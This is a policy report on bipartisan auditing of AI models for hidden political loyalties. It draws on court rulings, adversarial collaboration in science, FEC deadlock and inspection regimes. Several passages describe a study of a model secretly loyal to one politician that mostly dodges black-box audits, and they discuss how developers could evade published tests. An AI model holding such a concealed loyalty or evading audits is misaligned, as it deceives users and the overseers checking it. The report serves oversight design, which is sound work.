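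A federal audit commission with seats for both parties now also faces a legal obstacle. Congress has often created agencies whose members serve fixed terms and can't all belong to one party. One was the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. In March 2025, President Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners, leaving only two Republicans, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). The statute required grounds such as neglect or misconduct, but Trump alleged neither and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

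On 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld the firings in *Trump v. Slaughter*. They held that the president must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises executive power on his behalf. They had little doubt that the FTC's power was executive, because it makes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them under about 80 statutes. They also overruled whatever was left of a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

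Press and legal accounts differ on what this did to party balance. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) says the ruling effectively ended the requirement that the FTC be bipartisan. The law firm Cooley's commentary, *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Authority Over Independent Federal Agencies*, points out that the rules on whom a president may fire are separate from the rules on whom a president may appoint. For example, no more than three of the Securities and Exchange Commission's five members may still belong to the same party. Cooley adds that some lawyers think these party limits may be vulnerable too.

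Cooley's reading of the law looks right, but Michigan Public's description is closer to how such a body would work in practice. A cap of three members per party stops a president from appointing a fourth Republican, but it doesn't require the president to appoint any Democrats. When Cooley published its commentary, the Securities and Exchange Commission had three commissioners, all Republicans, which broke no rule. If an AI audit commission worked this way, a president who was its main suspect could fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty.

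The majority in that ruling declined to define the limits of executive power and left open the status of the Federal Reserve. It also noted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, citing a passage in *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case about the Federal Election Commission. That passage allowed congressional appointees to do the kind of investigative and informative work that a congressional committee could do itself. A body that only examined models and published its findings might therefore be able to keep party nominees whom the president couldn't fire, especially if it sat inside the legislature, as the Foundation for American Innovation proposes for its evaluator. It would probably lose that protection if Congress also let it fine a developer or order an agency to stop using a model. The ruling doesn't cover state commissions like California's, because the president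 doesn't appoint or supervise their members, but a state would find it much harder to get access to a model inside the Pentagon.

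## Agreeing the tests before anyone looks

Even a well-chosen audit team can argue indefinitely about whether a model's kinder treatment of one governor reflects loyalty or chance if its members didn't agree beforehand what would count as loyalty.

Scientists with rival theories have the same problem. Some deal with it through adversarial collaboration, in which the rivals design a study together. Before they collect any data, they agree on the question, the method, what each theory predicts and what each possible result would mean. They often add a neutral arbiter, who runs the study and settles arguments.

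### Kahneman, Hertwig and the bank teller

In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) used this method on a dispute about a reasoning error. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had told people about Linda, an imaginary woman who studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

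Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" partly caused the error, since "friends and colleagues" can mean two separate groups. He proposed a clearer phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", and predicted it would remove the error. Kahneman predicted the error would remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a description. Different groups saw different descriptions, and the table shows their average estimates.

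| Experiment | Bank tellers | Feminist bank tellers, with "and" | Feminist bank tellers, with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Students also judged one unrelated category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2. No other category (Hertwig's idea) | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3. Five other categories, ranked first (Kahneman's idea) | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman. Under the rules, each man could then propose one more, and each man's experiment supported his own side. Hertwig's phrase removed the error in his experiment, but the error came back in Kahneman's. The two published a joint paper with separate interpretations. Twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* repeated the comparison of the two phrases with 1,032 people, and the result again went against Hertwig's explanation.

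In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman says that researchers tend to choose experiments that favour their own theory without being fully aware of it. Political parties would probably do the same when designing tests for an AI model, so no party should design them alone.

Mellers and colleagues also drew up rules for future collaborations, two of which would suit an audit particularly well. The arbiter records everyone's predictions, so nobody can misremember them later. The arbiter also controls the data and can publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating.

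### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration, the Cogitate Consortium, tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central role. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and it is located mainly towards the back of the brain.

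Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in February 2023 as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*. Supporters of both theories had agreed on what would count as a pass or a fail, but neutral teams collected and analysed the data. These teams used a third of the sample to refine their methods and the rest for the final test.

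The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in 120 of them and with magnetic sensors outside the head in 102. The other 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

Both theories had some success. Software could tell from activity in either region whether someone was looking at a face or an object. But it could reliably tell which way a face was pointing only from activity at the back of the brain, which counted against the workspace theory. That theory also predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this. Integrated information theory predicted activity at the back for as long as the picture lasted, and 25 of the 657 electrodes there showed this.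 It also predicted a sustained connection between areas at the back, but the researchers didn't find one.

The researchers had registered one measure of connections between brain areas in advance, and it supported neither theory. A second measure found brief connections with the prefrontal cortex at the times the workspace theory predicted. Without the registered plan, a supporter of that theory could have reported only the second measure, and readers would have had no way to know.

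The results didn't end the dispute. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the consortium declined to give a verdict, and supporters of the workspace theory published their own reading of the data. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes the debate between the camps as acrimonious at times. After the consortium presented its first results in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. One of their complaints was that the experiments hadn't tested the theory's core ideas.

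Ferrante and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They tested each theory's claim about where in the brain consciousness arises, so a theorist could respond to a bad result by changing the location and keeping the theory. A party could likewise respond to an awkward audit by saying that the tests missed what really matters. Prominent supporters of both theories are still working together, though. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes their plans for further tests in monkeys and mice.

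### Why use the method if nobody changes their mind

The psychologists Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock are among the method's main advocates. Their *In bed with the enemy* recommends it as an alternative to the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder. *Keep your enemies close*, which they wrote with two colleagues, argues that existing reforms such as registering a study in advance still let researchers choose definitions that protect their favourite theory. A rival who has to approve those definitions is more likely to object.

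That argument applies well to audits, where the definition of a loyal answer is the easiest thing to manipulate. If Republicans alone wrote the definition, they could choose one that fitted only a Democratic governor.

The evidence that adversarial collaboration changes minds is poor. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, but thought the results were very good and would do it again. They rarely gave up their original theory, though many came away with a more detailed view of the problem. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Even these findings may be too favourable, because nobody who had abandoned a project replied and two of the three researchers who ran the survey advocate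 the method.

Kahneman was more pessimistic, and expected adversaries to go back on their commitments in good faith. He and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, once disagreed about an effect they were studying. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. When that result came in, she would explain within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she tested his theory. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit" of knowing the result.

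A party whose leader fails an audit would surely find those 15 points too. But an audit can be useful without persuading either party. Its main readers are officials, judges and voters, and a signed prediction shows them when a party rejects a test it approved a month earlier. Readers of the 2021 ballot review in Arizona, which one faction ran without fixed procedures, had no such record to check the review against.

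### What the parties would sign

Before anyone sends the model a prompt, two parties could agree on six things:

1. They agree on a closed list of suspected principals, for example ten names from each party.
2. They use the same scenarios for every name. In one, the model might summarise a politician's expenses, which include a suspicious payment to a relative's company.
3. They choose at least one matched control for each suspect, meaning a comparable person whom neither party suspects. The auditors repeat every scenario with the control's name.
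4. They set a threshold for how much more often the model must protect the suspect than the control, and how unlikely the gap must be to arise by chance.
5. They set a rule for reruns. Any suspect who crosses the threshold gets one more test with new scenarios, and a finding counts only if the second test agrees.
6. They sign a statement of what it would mean if no suspect crossed the threshold.

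In the expenses scenario, both sides can see whether the summary mentions the payment, which is more like counting ballots than judging whether an answer sounds friendly. When replies do need judgement, the graders shouldn't know which politician a reply is about. Clark (2022) cites studies showing that scientists' politics affect how they evaluate research, and party nominees are unlikely to be more neutral. Software can replace each name with "the politician" before grading.

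A fair swap is harder with real people. If the suspect once went to prison for fraud and the control didn't, the model might have a legitimate reason to treat their expenses differently.

### Swapping the principal's name

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* includes a small test of this kind. Lamerton and Roger ran the same black-box tests on their 7-billion-parameter model, which was loyal to one politician, using that politician's name and four other names. They collected 50 replies for each name. The replies revealed the loyalty 18% of the time when the tests used that politician's name, and appeared to show a loyalty 4% to 8% of the time when they used the others.

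The comparison provides a baseline for the 18%. An auditor who tested only one of the other politicians might have seen a few loyal-looking replies and accused the wrong person.

However, the sample was too small to show much about any single pair. The real principal had 9 hits in 50, and the closest control had 4. If the model treated the two alike, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 23% of the time. Pooling all four controls gives stronger evidence, since chance would produce a gap as big as the one between the principal and the pooled controls roughly 1% of the time.

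The test also used both the principal's name and the circumstances that trigger the loyalty, which real auditors would have to guess. When Lamerton and Roger gave Petri, their automated auditor, only a name, its scores didn't separate the real principal from the other politicians. When they gave it both, the real principal stood out on three of its four scores.

The choice of control can also change an audit's result. Lamerton and Roger's less selective model showed loyal behaviour in 9 of 17 conversations about one other politician and in none of 11 about another. If auditors had used only the first politician as a control, they would have seen little difference between the suspected beneficiary and the control, and might have cleared a model with a hidden loyalty. If they had used only the second, they might have mistaken a preference for a whole group of politicians for loyalty to one.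 Auditors should therefore compare each suspected beneficiary with several controls, including some from the same party.

### How many names and how many replies

Testing many names creates false alarms. If a clean model has a 5% chance of failing each test and the tests are independent, the chance that it fails at least one of 20 is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 20 names is then tested at 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, even if the tests aren't independent.

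A stricter threshold makes real loyalties harder to detect, so the auditors need more replies. For a suspect with a true hit rate of p₁ and a control with a rate of p₂, a standard approximation for the number of replies needed per name is

n = [a√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. The value of a depends on the threshold. For a test of a difference in either direction, it is 1.96 at 5% and 3.02 at 0.25%. The value of b depends on the power, the chance of detecting a real gap, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

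| True rates for suspect and control | Replies per name, 5% threshold | Replies per name, 0.25% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 18% and 6% | 114 | 218 |
| 12% and 6% | 356 | 679 |
| 9% and 6% | 1,209 | 2,302 |

The first row is close to Lamerton and Roger's result. With only 50 replies per name, the chance of detecting that gap would be about 45% at the 5% threshold and about 12% at the 0.25% threshold.

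Testing 20 suspects with one control each, at 218 replies per name, requires 8,720 replies. A machine can produce these easily, though graders might have to check 500 or more that look loyal. The replies also need to come from many different prompts.

The bottom row is more worrying because a careful attacker would aim for a small gap, and detecting a gap of 3 percentage points takes more than ten times as much testing as detecting one of 12. Averaging results across scenarios can also shrink the gap. If the model protects its principal in only one scenario out of ten, a 12-point gap in that scenario becomes a 1.2-point gap in the average.

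The auditors could instead test each scenario separately. With ten scenarios and 20 names, they would run 200 tests, each with a threshold of 0.025%. Detecting the 12-point gap would then take about 300 replies per name in each scenario, or roughly 120,000 in total. This is still practical for automated tests and is probably better than relying on the average alone.

### Practising on models with known loyalties

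These calculations account for chance errors but not bad tests. If the expenses scenario makes even clean models behave oddly, more replies will only make the auditors more confident in a wrong answer. The team should first calibrate its method on models that neutral engineers know to be clean or disloyal, with the auditors examining them without knowing which are which.

For example, a team that used Petri without calibrating it could easily have accused the clean model that often looked loyal in Lamerton and Roger's tests.

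Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many models. If a team examines 20 clean models and flags none, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. It would need to clear 59 in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. The hit rate is just as hard to measure. If the team catches 10 of 20 disloyal models, its hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Making dozens of small disloyal models is affordable, but making dozens as large as a leading commercial model may not be, and results from small models might not carry over to large ones.

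Calibration could also expose partisan auditors. The engineers could plant equal numbers of loyalties to Democrats and Republicans, matched for difficulty. If the Republican auditors caught most of the loyalties to Democrats but few of those to Republicans, everyone would know to allow for that bias in their later findings.

The parties can also use the measured rates to write their statement for an audit that finds nothing. Suppose the method catches 50% of disloyal models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and this model had a 5% chance of being disloyal before the audit. If the audit finds nothing, that chance falls to about 2.7%. The parties should report the hit rate and the gap the test could detect, and state that the auditors didn't test for loyalty to anyone outside the list.

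On the same numbers, a flag also raises the chance of disloyalty only to about 34%, so a flagged model would still probably be clean. If a second, independent test also flags the model, the chance rises to 84%, which supports the rerun rule. But requiring two flags would reduce the hit rate from 50% to 25% if both tests were the same size, so the second should be larger. A harmless quirk of the model that caused a false alarm in the first test may well cause another in the second.

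### Keeping the tests secret

One objection is that a dishonest developer could use a published protocol to learn what to hide from. Whoever planted a loyalty wants the audit to fail, whereas the participants in the Cogitate experiment had no reason to make either theory fail.

The parties could publish the number of suspects, the threshold, the sample size and the rerun rule, but keep the names and prompts sealed until the audit is over. Until then, they would publish only a hash of the names and prompts, like the hashes for Brazil's voting software. Once the auditors release the prompts, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that nobody rewrote them after seeing the results. Sealing the names also makes it harder for a party to list someone just to embarrass them.

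Both parties have to approve the tests, so each could leak them to a leader it wanted to protect. One solution is for the parties to agree on a template and a scoring rule, then write their scenarios separately. The arbiter would check that each scenario follows the template, and neither party would see the other's scenarios until testing ended.

Sealing also stops protecting a prompt once it has been used, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can read what the auditors type. A secure enclave like the one in the Gemini pilot would help. Without one, the team needs new scenarios for each audit.

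Fixed tests also can't find a principal nobody listed, or a loyalty that appears only in situations nobody thought of. The team should reserve part of its time and budget, perhaps a third, for investigators to follow whatever looks strange. This search needs its own safeguard, because an investigator who tests 500 ideas on a clean model at a 5% threshold can expect about 25 to look significant by chance.

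Anything the free search finds should therefore count as a lead until it passes a new test on new replies. The Cogitate teams similarly kept the data used to refine their methods separate from the data for the final test. The parties could also adopt the rule that gave Kahneman and Hertwig one extra experiment each. If each party picked its best lead, there would be only two tests to correct for, and each could have a threshold of 2.5%. Confirming a gap like the one in Lamerton and Roger's test would then take about 139 replies per name.

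## Voting rules, deadlock and mutual veto

Two parties that have agreed on their tests still need a rule for when to start an audit and what to do if they interpret the results differently. The voting rule affects how many disloyal models the team catches and how many clean ones it accuses.

### How the rule changes the errors

Suppose a Republican and a Democrat audit the same model separately. Each flags 50% of disloyal models and 10% of clean ones, and their mistakes are independent.

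If one flag is enough, a disloyal model escapes only when both auditors miss it, which happens 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5), so the team's hit rate is 75%. A clean model passes only when both auditors clear it, which happens 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so the false-alarm rate is 19%. If both must flag the model, the hit rate falls to 25% and the false-alarm rate to 1%.

Which rule is better depends on what happens after a model is flagged. Among 1,000 models of which 50 are disloyal, the one-flag rule catches about 38 disloyal models and wrongly flags about 181 clean ones. The two-flag rule catches about 13 and wrongly flags about 10. The looser rule catches 25 more disloyal models but wrongly flags 171 more clean ones, so it is worth using only if missing a disloyal model is at least about seven times as bad as flagging a clean one. That is plausible if a flag leads to another week of testing,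 but much less so if it is immediately made public in the press.

Real auditors' mistakes won't be fully independent, because both auditors will read many of the same replies. If they always made the same mistakes, both voting rules would give 50% and 10%.

The calculation also assumes that everyone votes honestly. A party whose leader is the suspect has a reason to vote no whatever the evidence, and the other party may want to vote yes. The table gives the team's hit rate, then its false-alarm rate.

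| How the two auditors vote | One flag is enough | Both must flag |
|---|---|---|
| Both honestly | 75%, 19% | 25%, 1% |
| One honestly, one always no | 50%, 10% | 0%, 0% |
| One honestly, one always yes | 100%, 100% | 50%, 10% |
| One always yes, one always no | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |

Requiring both auditors to flag a model prevents a determined accuser from condemning a clean model alone, while accepting one flag prevents a determined defender from blocking a valid finding. If both auditors vote for their own side, as in the bottom row, the voting rule alone decides the result, so the result is not evidence about the model.

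### The Federal Election Commission

The US Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance law, works under a version of the two-flag rule. Congress created it in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. The U.S. Code's *Federal Election Commission* provisions give it six voting members and allow no more than three from the same party. Four must vote yes before it can investigate, sue, make a rule or issue an advisory opinion. Each party normally has three seats, so each needs at least one vote from the other side to act.

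Most FEC cases begin with a complaint. Staff lawyers study it and recommend whether the commissioners should find "reason to believe" that someone broke the law. As *The Positive Power of Three at the FEC* explains, that finding needs four votes, so a 3–3 tie defeats it.

The frequency of ties depends heavily on what one counts. Some of the earlier figures come from congressional testimony by Bradley Smith, a former Republican commissioner (Smith 2019, in *Oversight of the Federal Election Commission*). The later figures come from the FEC's *Responses to Supplemental Questions from the Minority Members* (2023), which covers 471 closed cases that commissioners had discussed in private session.

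| Measure | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement votes that tied or fell short of four | 1996–2006 | 2.8% |
| Enforcement matters that deadlocked | 2014 | 24.4% |
| Discussed cases with at least one split vote | April 2019 to September 2023 | 63% |
| Discussed cases that split on every vote except closing the file | April 2019 to September 2023 | 14% |

The 63% figure makes the FEC look more divided than it was. In *Supplemental Responses*, the Republican commissioners Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor point out that commissioners sometimes propose a motion they expect to lose, to put their view on record. The figure also leaves out 168 cases that the commissioners settled without discussion. In a count ending slightly earlier, including these cases reduces the share with any split vote from 64% to 46.7%, and the share that split throughout from 14% to 10.3%. The objection is sound,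 though the three commissioners had their own record to defend.

Even so, deadlock seems to have become more common. The Brennan Center, which favours stricter enforcement, found that the FEC failed to fully answer 4.9% of requests for advisory opinions per year from 1975 to 2007, and 24.1% from 2008 to 2018. *Federal Election Commission Divided*, which analyses more than 5,000 votes since 1990, also finds a steep rise, though it cautions against attributing all of it to ideology. The voting rule stayed the same throughout, so a rule that produces few ties while the parties mostly cooperate may produce many once they stop.

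### Protecting a leader or blocking a prosecution

The commission's record on Donald Trump looks as if his party used its veto to protect its leader. By September 2023, staff lawyers had recommended a reason-to-believe finding in 26 closed cases involving Trump, his committees or his family. The FEC's *Responses to Questions from the Minority Members* (2025) adds six more. The commission adopted none of these 32 recommendations.

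It also rejects many recommendations about other people. From January 2010 to September 2023, it accepted only 7 of 59 recommendations in cases about illegal coordination between campaigns and outside groups. At that rate, the chance of it rejecting all 32 Trump recommendations would be about 2% if the cases were independent. But some of the cases may concern the same events, so the rejections are weaker evidence of favouritism than the 2% figure suggests.

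Republican commissioners may also have objected to enforcement in general. In a letter quoted by the Investigative Reporting Workshop, two former commissioners complained that Republicans "largely refuse to enforce the law against anybody, Democrat or Republican". Dickerson and Trainor voted to clear both Joe Biden and Trump when each was accused of becoming a candidate before saying so. In a rival-faction audit, a party that believed nobody should inspect a private company's models might likewise block every inquiry, including those into its opponents.

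Smith defends the FEC's even split. If commissioners vote only for their party, he argues, a tie-breaking seventh member would let the majority punish the minority. The Federal Communications Commission has five members, and under one chairman it divided 3–2 along party lines on 26% of its major orders. A campaign regulator that convicted people by such votes would have little legitimacy. Smith notes that even a group that wanted to abolish the FEC defended the agency's investigations of Republicans, because at least one Republican had voted for each.

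This is a good argument for requiring both parties' votes before punishing anyone, but a weaker one for requiring them before opening an investigation. Among cases the FEC closed in the 2024 fiscal year, staff lawyers had recommended an investigation in 27, and the commissioners approved six. An investigation can be expensive and embarrassing for an innocent person, but blocking it can prevent anyone from learning whether the person is innocent.

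### Stopping a commission by emptying its seats

An evenly split body can also stop working because it has too few members. According to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026), a Republican commissioner left the FEC in January 2025 to work for Vice President JD Vance. Trump removed a Democratic commissioner weeks later, and another Republican resigned by the end of April. This left three members, one short of the four needed to act. The last Republican left in October.

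By October 2026, the FEC had not resolved an enforcement case or approved a new penalty since May 2025. Its backlog had doubled in a year, from 154 cases to 307. In July 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress asked the agency to help prevent AI chatbots from misleading voters about the midterms. One of the two remaining commissioners replied that the agency could not proceed.

On 1 December, a Senate committee approved two Republican FEC nominees on a party-line vote (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate had not voted as of 2 December, and nearly a third of the cases in the backlog were close to the five-year time limit for bringing them.

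Like the FEC, the Election Assistance Commission is a balanced body that has emptied out. In July 2026, Trump dismissed both Democrats on the four-seat commission, citing the Supreme Court ruling in *Slaughter*. The remaining Republican resigned, according to NHPR's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026).

An AI audit law could reduce this risk by letting any remaining member continue an inquiry and publish evidence. It shouldn't let one party's remaining members declare a model disloyal alone, or a president could control the verdict by dismissing the other party's nominees.

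### Michigan's canvassing boards in 2020

Each Michigan county has a board of two Republicans and two Democrats that certifies its election results, and a state board with the same balance certifies the statewide totals. On 17 November 2020, the board in Wayne County, which includes Detroit, tied 2–2. Its two Republicans objected that the number of ballots didn't match the number of recorded voters in some precincts. Michigan Public's *Wayne County Board of Canvassers deadlocks then reverses and votes to certify* (2020) reports that all four members voted to certify a few hours later and asked the state to audit certain precincts.

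The next day the two Republicans tried to withdraw their votes, after Trump had reportedly contacted them. Experts told Detour Detroit that this would have no effect (*Wayne County canvassers certify election results, reversing earlier deadlock*). Six days after the county vote, one Republican on the state board joined its two Democrats in certifying Biden's victory by about 154,000 votes, and the other Republican abstained (Michigan Public's *Michigan certifies Nov. 3 election results in 3-0 vote*, 2020).

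The result therefore didn't change, but the state board came within one vote of a tie. A tie at the county level would have sent the decision to the state board, and a court could have ordered the state board to act. Courts had broken the state board's ties before. When the board couldn't agree on whether it had the power to investigate complaints about a petition, the Michigan Court of Appeals ruled in *Michigan Civil Rights Initiative v Board of State Canvassers* (2005) that it didn't.

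In 2022, Michigan voters removed most of the discretion that had made a tie dangerous. The *Constitution of Michigan of 1963* now calls certification a "ministerial, clerical, nondiscretionary duty", and board members must base it only on the official vote returns. An audit law could also remove discretion from the parts of an audit that need little judgement. For example, it could require the team to report when a model crosses a threshold the parties agreed on beforehand. That report wouldn't settle whether the model has a deliberate loyalty, because a measurement can't establish who caused the behaviour or why.

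### Inspectors from rival blocs in Korea and Vietnam

Two Cold War inspection bodies drew some of their members from opposing sides. Both had difficulty reaching agreement, and even more difficulty getting access.

The 1953 armistice in Korea created the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check that neither side was bringing in new weapons or extra troops. The American-led United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. Inspection teams with equal numbers of members from each pair watched five ports of entry in the North and five in the South, and other teams were available to investigate suspected violations.

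The Swedes and Swiss complained that the North showed them very little and that their Polish and Czechoslovak colleagues blocked investigations. The United Nations Command also suspected the communist inspectors of spying in the South. In 1956 the Command ended inspections there and the teams in the North withdrew too, leaving the commission at the border with almost nothing to inspect. A year later the Command announced that it would no longer observe the ban on new weapons.

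The International Control Commission, created in 1954 to supervise the ceasefire in Vietnam, had three members: India as chair, Canada from the Western side and Poland from the communist side. Most decisions needed a majority, but a finding on a violation that could restart the war had to be unanimous. If the members disagreed, they had to send majority and minority reports to the governments that had negotiated the ceasefire.

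In June 1962, India and Canada reported that North Vietnam was sending armed personnel and supplies into the South, and that South Vietnam was accepting American military aid that the agreement didn't allow. Poland dissented. In February 1965, India and Poland reported on American bombing of the North, while Canada issued a separate statement blaming Northern aggression. Having a third member prevented a permanent tie, and because members could report separately, none could suppress the others' conclusions. But the outside governments were already taking sides in the war and did little with the reports.

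Both commissions worked between armed enemies who could close a port or road to inspectors, so their record probably understates how well joint inspection would work within a democracy. The record does show that a fair vote has little value when the people under inspection control access.

### Four decisions that need different rules

A joint audit team has to decide whether to open an inquiry, what access its investigators get, what finding to state and what to publish. A mutual veto at all four stages could block most audits. Even if a reluctant party agreed 80% of the time at each stage, only 41% of audits would get through all four (0.8⁴).

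Two arms-control treaties handle the first decision in nearly opposite ways. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-seat Executive Council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, at least 30 of the 51 council members would have to approve an inspection. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote for inspection under the first treaty and a vote against it under the second.

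The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule would suit audits for hidden loyalties better, because a suspect's allies couldn't stop an inquiry without support from many others. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared retaliation, or embarrassment if inspectors found nothing. Making audits easier to start likewise doesn't guarantee that anyone will request one, as with the right of Brazil's parties to inspect voting software.

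Germany gives a similar right to a political minority. If a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, its lower house, ask for a committee of inquiry, the house must create one. An opposition of that size can therefore investigate a government that controls a majority. After the 2013 election, the opposition held only 127 of 631 seats, well short of a quarter. The Bundestag temporarily changed its rules so that 120 members could demand an inquiry, but the change depended on the majority's goodwill.

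A rule based on a quarter of the seats would let a party with three seats on a ten-seat audit team open an inquiry alone. It would need a yearly limit on inquiries, or that party could keep the developer busy all year. The four stages could then work like this:

| Decision | Possible rule | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | A quarter of the team can open one, up to a yearly limit | A suspect's party blocks the search |
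| Grant access | The law sets the access, and three-quarters of the team can narrow it | A developer's allies withhold evidence |
| State a finding | At least one member from each party must agree that a model is disloyal | One party makes a partisan accusation |
| Publish | The evidence comes out after a fixed period, with only genuine secrets removed | A party buries an awkward result |

Separating the decision to investigate a model from the decision to flag it can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose either of the two auditors from the first example can open an inquiry, so 75% of disloyal models and 19% of clean ones get a larger test. If that test has an 80% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, and its mistakes are independent of the auditors', the procedure catches 60% of disloyal models and wrongly flags about 0.4% of clean ones. Requiring both auditors to flag a model at the start takes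 less testing, but it catches only 25% of disloyal models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

The rule for stating a finding still lets a suspect's party block one. It may be safer to accept that the team will sometimes have no agreed finding, and release the evidence anyway, than to rely on a neutral chair to decide those cases.

### Community Notes and agreement across a divide

X's Community Notes system lets users add context to misleading posts. It requires agreement between people who usually disagree, without giving any person or party a veto. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A program looks for patterns in the ratings and fits a formula that is roughly

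predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The program infers each rater's viewpoint from which notes they like, without using labels for who is liberal or conservative. A note normally appears to the public if its helpfulness score reaches 0.40 after the formula accounts for support that comes from the note's slant.

In a simplified example, ratings run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. Ninety raters on one side give a note 1, and ten on the other side give it 0. Its average is 0.9, so it would win an ordinary vote. But a slant of 0.5 explains every rating, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The note's helpfulness score is therefore 0, and it stays hidden. If everyone on both sides gives another note 1, slant can't explain the ratings, so that note's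 helpfulness score is 0.5 and it appears.

Few notes pass this test. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined about 1.76 million notes written up to March 2025 and found that more than 90% never reached the public. Some of the unpublished notes were surely wrong, redundant or unnecessary, so this doesn't mean the system missed 90% of the useful corrections. Published notes seem fairly reliable. Medical researchers checked a sample of those about COVID-19 vaccines and judged about 97% accurate. Like the two-flag rule, the system therefore produces few false alarms but many misses.

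An audit team of ten is too small for the formula, which needs many ratings to tell viewpoint from quality. The team could instead ask several thousand volunteers to rate pairs of a model's replies, such as its summaries of two politicians' expenses. If volunteers from both parties saw the same favouritism, the finding would be hard to dismiss as partisan. But volunteers can judge only the replies they see, so they couldn't say whether the auditors had searched in the right places. Supporters of a suspected leader might also refuse to rate any evidence against that leader as convincing, and the formula would then treat true evidence as slanted. The formula would therefore be better as a way to find especially persuasive evidence than as a condition for publishing.

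### Separate signed reports

If the parties can't agree, each could sign and publish its own report, so that no one could be silenced by a veto. In the invented figures for a rival-faction audit, auditors who find a loyalty report it 95% of the time. If the suspect's party could veto the only report, that rate could fall close to zero in the cases that matter most.

But readers learn little from a report that everyone could have predicted. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is secretly loyal to a Democratic governor. If Republican auditors accuse 90% of models with this loyalty and 60% of models without it, their accusation raises the chance only to about 7%. If Democratic auditors accuse just 10% of models with the loyalty and 0.1% of models without it, their accusation raises the chance to 84%. A single member who breaks with their party may therefore be more informative than the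 rest of the team.

The FEC already has something like separate reports. After a tie, commissioners on each side can publish signed statements explaining their votes. Courts then generally treat the reasons of those who voted to dismiss the case as the commission's own, as Smith and the FEC's *Statement on Voting Decisions* (2022) both explain. This gives the side that blocked the case an advantage in any later lawsuit.

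Some Democratic commissioners responded by refusing to close deadlocked files. The FEC's *Statement Regarding Concluded Matters* (2022) quotes one of them, Ellen Weintraub, describing this as "the one small power that is left" to commissioners who wanted enforcement. She also said such cases were rare, citing an FEC court filing that compared at least 594 matters closed over about four years with seven that a plaintiff accused the commission of wrongly holding open. But the law keeps a file confidential while it is open, so a deadlock over enforcement can also delay publication.

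When the FEC closes a file, the public can usually read the staff lawyers' recommendation alongside the votes. These records show that the commission rejected all 32 recommendations about Trump. An AI audit could go further by publishing the neutral engineers' report on a fixed date, even if the parties had not agreed on a finding. Each party would then add its own interpretation to the jointly signed log of probes, so readers could see which facts the parties accepted and where they disagreed about what those facts meant.

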